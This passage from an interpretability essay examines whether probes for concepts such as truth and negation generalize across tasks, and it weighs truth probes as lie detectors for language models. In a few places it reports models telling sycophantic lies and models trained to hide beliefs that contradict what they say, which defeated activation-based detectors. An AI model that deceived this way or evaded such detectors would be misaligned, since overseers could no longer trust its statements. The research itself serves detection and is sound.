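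Li and Webb's results show at least that abstractness isn't enough to make a concept shared. The roles A and B were equally abstract in all conditions, but the flip rate ranged from near 0% to 100%. In ordinary text, abstractness and breadth are hard to separate, because an abstract concept such as negation also occurs in texts on every subject.

An experimenter could separate the effect of a concept's meaning from the effect of how widely it is used by training a model on artificial text with two invented words. "Dax" would mean "not" but occur only in sentences about the weather, and the text would have no other way to express negation. "Blicket" would name a striped fruit and occur in recipes, stories, sums and letters. The words would be equally frequent. After training, the experimenter would compute a direction for each word from familiar contexts and test it in a context where the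 word had never appeared. The prediction is that only the direction for "blicket" will work there. If "dax" transferred equally well, broad training wouldn't be necessary for a concept to be shared, and if "blicket" failed, broad training wouldn't be sufficient. The experimenter should repeat the test late in training, since Li and Webb found that a general code can appear long after a model becomes accurate.

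Some results already count against the simplest version of the prediction. Opposites presumably appear in many contexts in language models' training data, yet Opiełka and colleagues found that the directions driving answers to open questions were nearly perpendicular to those driving answers to multiple-choice questions. Park's invented cities and the five choice tasks also suggest that broad training leads to shared concepts mainly when the tasks need the same computation. Researchers who add this condition have to specify beforehand which tasks need the same computation, or they could explain away any failure.

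For zugzwang, one could train some networks on two games in which it occurs and others on six, keeping the total number of zugzwang positions equal between the groups, and then test both groups on a seventh game. The networks trained on six games should transfer the concept better. If they did no better across repeated training runs, the prediction would be wrong for zugzwang.

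## From "found in several tasks" to "general": the argument premise by premise

If a zugzwang probe worked on a game that had played no part in its training, it would be tempting to conclude that the network has a general concept of zugzwang. Claims about number, position and negation often take the same step. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A probe can read the concept from the network's activations in every task tested.
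2. The probes read the same representation in each task.
3. The network uses that representation in the same way in each task.
4. The tested tasks stand for the untested ones.

Therefore, the network has a general concept, and a probe or intervention built on it will work in new settings.

Truth is a good test case for this argument. A truth probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true. The activations usually come from the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. Researchers hope to use these probes as lie detectors, which would have to work in settings nobody has tested.

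### Cues that accompany truth

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a case involving a rebuilt version of an earlier truth probe, a small neural network trained on activations for statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. In LLaMA-30B, a Meta model, the probes classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly, although their training data excluded that subject. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37 to 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

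A probe without any relevant information would be right about half the time, so a score of 37% suggests that the probes were detecting something that goes with truth in sentences without "not" and with falsehood in sentences with it. One candidate is whether the sentence would be true without the "not". This holds for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", although only the first is true.

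Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a repair that separates truth from a cue of this kind. They approximate the activation for a statement about topic $i$ as

$$\hat a=\mu_i+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Since $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the sentence without "not" is true, $t_P$ represents the cue described above.

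The formula explains why it isn't enough to train on affirmative sentences. True and false affirmative sentences differ by $2(t_G+t_P)$, so a simple probe will measure activations along $t_G+t_P$. True and false negated sentences differ by $2(t_G-t_P)$. Along the probe's direction, that difference comes to

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P)=2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

This is negative if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and the probe then labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated sentences from false ones, so it works on negated sentences only if $t_G$ is longer.

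If the training data contains both kinds of sentence, one can estimate the two directions and keep only $t_G$. In LLaMA3-8B this direction had a ROC AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", though the training data included neither. A classifier based on the two directions was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in realistic scenarios.

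Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences had a ROC AUC near 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in LLaMA3-8B, each direction explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ became the stronger of the two, and the affirmative probe worked on negated sentences without correction.

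This is the order the formula predicts if $t_G$ gradually overtakes $t_P$. The model apparently computes whether Paris and France belong together before it accounts for "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had attributed the failure on negation to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the study counted any ROC AUC above 0.5 as success and tested each model at only one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally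 strong, so the mixed result may reflect the choice of layer as much as the model's ability.

Researchers can check whether a probe relies on a misleading cue by testing it on items where the cue and the concept disagree, such as negated sentences. Each test rules out only the cue it was designed for. Still, the history of truth probes shows that the objection can be answered in particular cases. Early probes detected a cue, but the models also represented truth.

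### One direction or a sum of several

Probes in different tasks can all detect the right concept and still rely on different representations. Even when the representations have the same geometry, their coordinates may differ. This happened for sums in text and in pictures, where Juan and colleagues needed a rotation to recover most of the effect. A rotated representation can reasonably be called the same concept, but fitting the rotation requires examples from the new task. A lie detector has no such examples for an unforeseen kind of lie, so the argument's conclusion about new settings holds only if the coordinates are shared.

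A small change in prompt format can change the direction that represents truth in a model. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so the main difference was between asking the model to judge a statement and merely showing it.

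However, a small cosine between two probes doesn't always mean that they read different things. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine that takes into account how much the activations actually vary along each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the activations have uncorrelated axes, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the two probes are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is $(100-9)/(100+9)$, or about 0.83, because the probes differ only along the axis where the data barely vary.

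In the researchers' experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If a task's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose outputs closely follow it should also do well. But ordinary cosines, including those between directions for negation or relations, can therefore understate how much two tasks share.

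Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, with a ROC AUC of about 0.55. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. The researchers conclude that the model has truth directions of varying generality, including some that cover all the domains tested.

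But a joint probe can succeed even if the tasks share no direction. In the invented network used earlier, the number $n$ is $(n,0)$ in task A and $(0,n)$ in task B. A probe that adds the two coordinates outputs $n$ in both tasks, but it is only the sum of two separate probes. It would fail on a further task whose numbers lie along a third axis. Testing the probe on a domain left out entirely from the joint training can distinguish a shared direction from such a sum. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrower ones.

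### Signals that don't decide the answer

The network may carry the same signal in two tasks but change its answer in only one. Negation is the clearest example. Yoon and colleagues found a causal negation signal in models that often repeated their original answer despite the negation. The models did this more often when they were more confident in that answer.

The network may still use negation the same way in both cases. As in the earlier example of the frog and the dog, "not" can shift the scores without changing the answer, so the same shift may overturn a weakly preferred answer but not a strongly preferred one. Researchers should therefore measure changes in scores as well as answers. But defending the premise this way weakens the conclusion, because an intervention with the same effect on the scores everywhere may still fail to change behaviour in a new setting.

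For truth, the evidence that the model uses the general direction at all is weak. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

where $a^+$ is the correct answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ the wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

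The effects are small, and the comparison favours the narrow directions because most of them came from factual data like the test questions. The general direction also reflects sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. The experiment shows that a direction can be good for detecting falsehoods but poor for correcting them, though with these limits it doesn't show that the model leaves its general truth direction unused.

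### Are the tested tasks representative?

Researchers choose tasks that are easy to generate and label, so the tasks often share a template. Success on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" may be weak evidence of success on a conversation in which a model misleads a customer.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) raises the corresponding problem for models, which is how to tell which other models should have a mechanism that researchers find in GPT-2. Other sciences draw conclusions about a population from a representative sample, but it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. The existing models are also a biased selection from those that could exist, because companies build them for their own purposes.

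Trott proposes five respects in which a mechanism might match between models: its function, when it appears in training, which layer it is in, how it connects to other components, and where it lies in the space of weights. Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine training runs at each of four sizes. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size, but their layer varied much more. A claim about when such heads develop would therefore generalise better than a claim about their layer.

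Trott also considers the objection that automated tools could soon analyse each new model directly, which would make generalising unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar to make sense of all the results. Another objection is that two mechanisms count as the same if they do the same job. Trott agrees that only doing the same job is strictly necessary, but argues that the other matches reveal further similarities and can strengthen the case.

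The same reasoning applies to tasks. Suppose researchers draw $n$ tasks at random from a well-defined population, and a probe fails on a share $f$ of that population. The chance that it passes all $n$ tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a probe fails on a fraction $f$ of all tasks, its chance of passing six tasks chosen at random is $(1-f)^6$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 39%. Six successes out of six are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with failure on more than a third of all tasks. To bring this upper limit on the failure rate below 5%, a probe would have to pass 59 tests in a row. Real test sets aren't random samples, so even 59 successes would be weak evidence of generality if all the tasks used one template.

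The tasks on which truth probes fail are also hard to predict. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on single calculations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average ROC AUC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similarly worded statements that listed five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was available to a probe. A researcher who varied only the subject matter would have missed the failure on longer lists.

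*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) shows how a large study can still cover too few kinds of task. Cooney tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. The fourth, which judged the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

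The best answer to the objection is to train on varied tasks and hold out whole kinds of task for the final test. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Researchers can also limit the claim to a stated range of tasks, so that readers can check whether the sample covers that range.

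### Features depend on the autoencoder's data

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid some of these problems because nobody has to choose a concept or label examples. But someone still has to choose the training text, and this choice affects which features the autoencoder finds.

A common form of autoencoder training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_f z_f$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$, $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ (zero or more), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose a concept has its own direction at right angles to everything else, and appears with strength $a$ in a share $p$ of the training tokens. Without a dictionary entry for it, the autoencoder's error on each of those tokens is $a^2$. With an entry, the best strength is $a-\lambda/2$, and the average saving over all tokens is

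$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. The saving is proportional to how often the concept occurs. If ko threats come up in one token in 100 of a collection of Go commentary but only one in a million of general web text, an entry for them is worth 10,000 times less in the second case. A dictionary of limited size will probably use the space for something else, even though the network represents ko threats in exactly the same way. The lack of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

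The data can also make a general concept look specific. Suppose a network has one direction for negation and a perpendicular one for recipes, each with strength 1, and the autoencoder's training data contains negation only in recipes. Representing a negated recipe sentence with two separate entries takes a total strength of 2. A single entry halfway between the two directions takes only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower for a combined "negation in recipes" feature. That feature would look domain-specific even though the network represents negation and recipes separately.

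If the data instead cover 20 subjects, the autoencoder would need 20 combined entries to do the same for all of them, but a single negation entry would work for every subject. An autoencoder with a small dictionary is more likely to learn the general feature, though a larger dictionary has room to split it by subject. How general a feature looks therefore depends on the data and the dictionary size as well as on the network. Even if a feature responds to negation in all 20 subjects, this is only the same kind of evidence as a successful probe, because the feature's activity doesn't show that the network uses it.

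One check would be to train several autoencoders on the same layer of the same network, each on different text, and see whether the feature recurs. Another is to test the feature's direction on text unlike any of the training text.

### When a concept fails to transfer

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure in a new domain doesn't show that the concept is specific to the old one, because a general direction may exist that the probe didn't find. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, for example, a probe that measures activations along $t_G+t_P$ can fail on negated sentences even though the general direction $t_G$ separates them well. The failure comes from $t_P$, a narrower direction that the probe mixes with $t_G$.

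A probe may also fail on a new task because no probe can read the concept there. With one of the instructions that Poulis and colleagues used, even a probe trained on statements that combined three arithmetic operations had a ROC AUC of only 0.59 on them. A failed transfer to that task would therefore show very little. Similarly, Lomasov and colleagues found a drop in accuracy on Chess960, but linear probes trained on Chess960 itself did no better on average.

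Sometimes the label means something different in the new task. Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as a lie. A perfect probe for literal truth would have a ROC AUC of 0 on this task, which would look like failure even though the probe had transferred successfully. A perfect probe for honesty in this sense would score 1. The researchers' probes scored about 0.55, so they matched neither concept well.

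Training can also change the distance between two domains. Truth probes detected sycophantic lies in Llama-70B with a ROC AUC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 afterward. This suggests that chat training moved the two representations apart and that the poor transfer isn't inherent to sycophancy.

Showing that a direction is domain-specific takes positive evidence. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed several general directions. They then removed directions shared by only some of the domains. New probes, each trained on what remained in one domain, were accurate in that domain and close to chance in the others. The directions these probes found were therefore domain-specific, but the concept of truth was not, because the same model also had general directions for it. Showing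 that a whole concept is domain-specific would require a second domain where the concept applies and a probe can read it, and a search that finds no shared directions. A network trained only on chess has no second domain, so studying it can't settle whether zugzwang is specific to chess.

### What each claim needs

The claims in the table mostly get stronger from top to bottom. The exceptions are that shared geometry is a weaker claim than shared coordinates, and that a shared causal role doesn't require either.

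| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable in tasks A and B | A probe for each task does better on new items than guessing and than the same probe on an untrained network |
| The probes read the concept rather than a cue | They still work where the cue and the concept disagree, as in negated sentences |
| The tasks share geometry | A rotation fitted on some values of the concept also aligns values left out of the fit, and does better than one fitted to shuffled labels |
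| The tasks share coordinates | A probe from A works in B without changes, nearly as well as B's own probe |
| The concept has the same causal role in both | In each task, changing the concept moves the scores as predicted, and by more than control directions drawn from real activations do |
| Both tasks use one representation | An intervention built in A works unchanged in B, and the tasks have no answer words in common |
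| The concept is general over a stated range of tasks | Probes and interventions also work on whole kinds of task kept out of training, which differ in subject, format and difficulty |
| The network has a general concept, without qualification | Success over a range so wide that no plausible kind of task remains untested |
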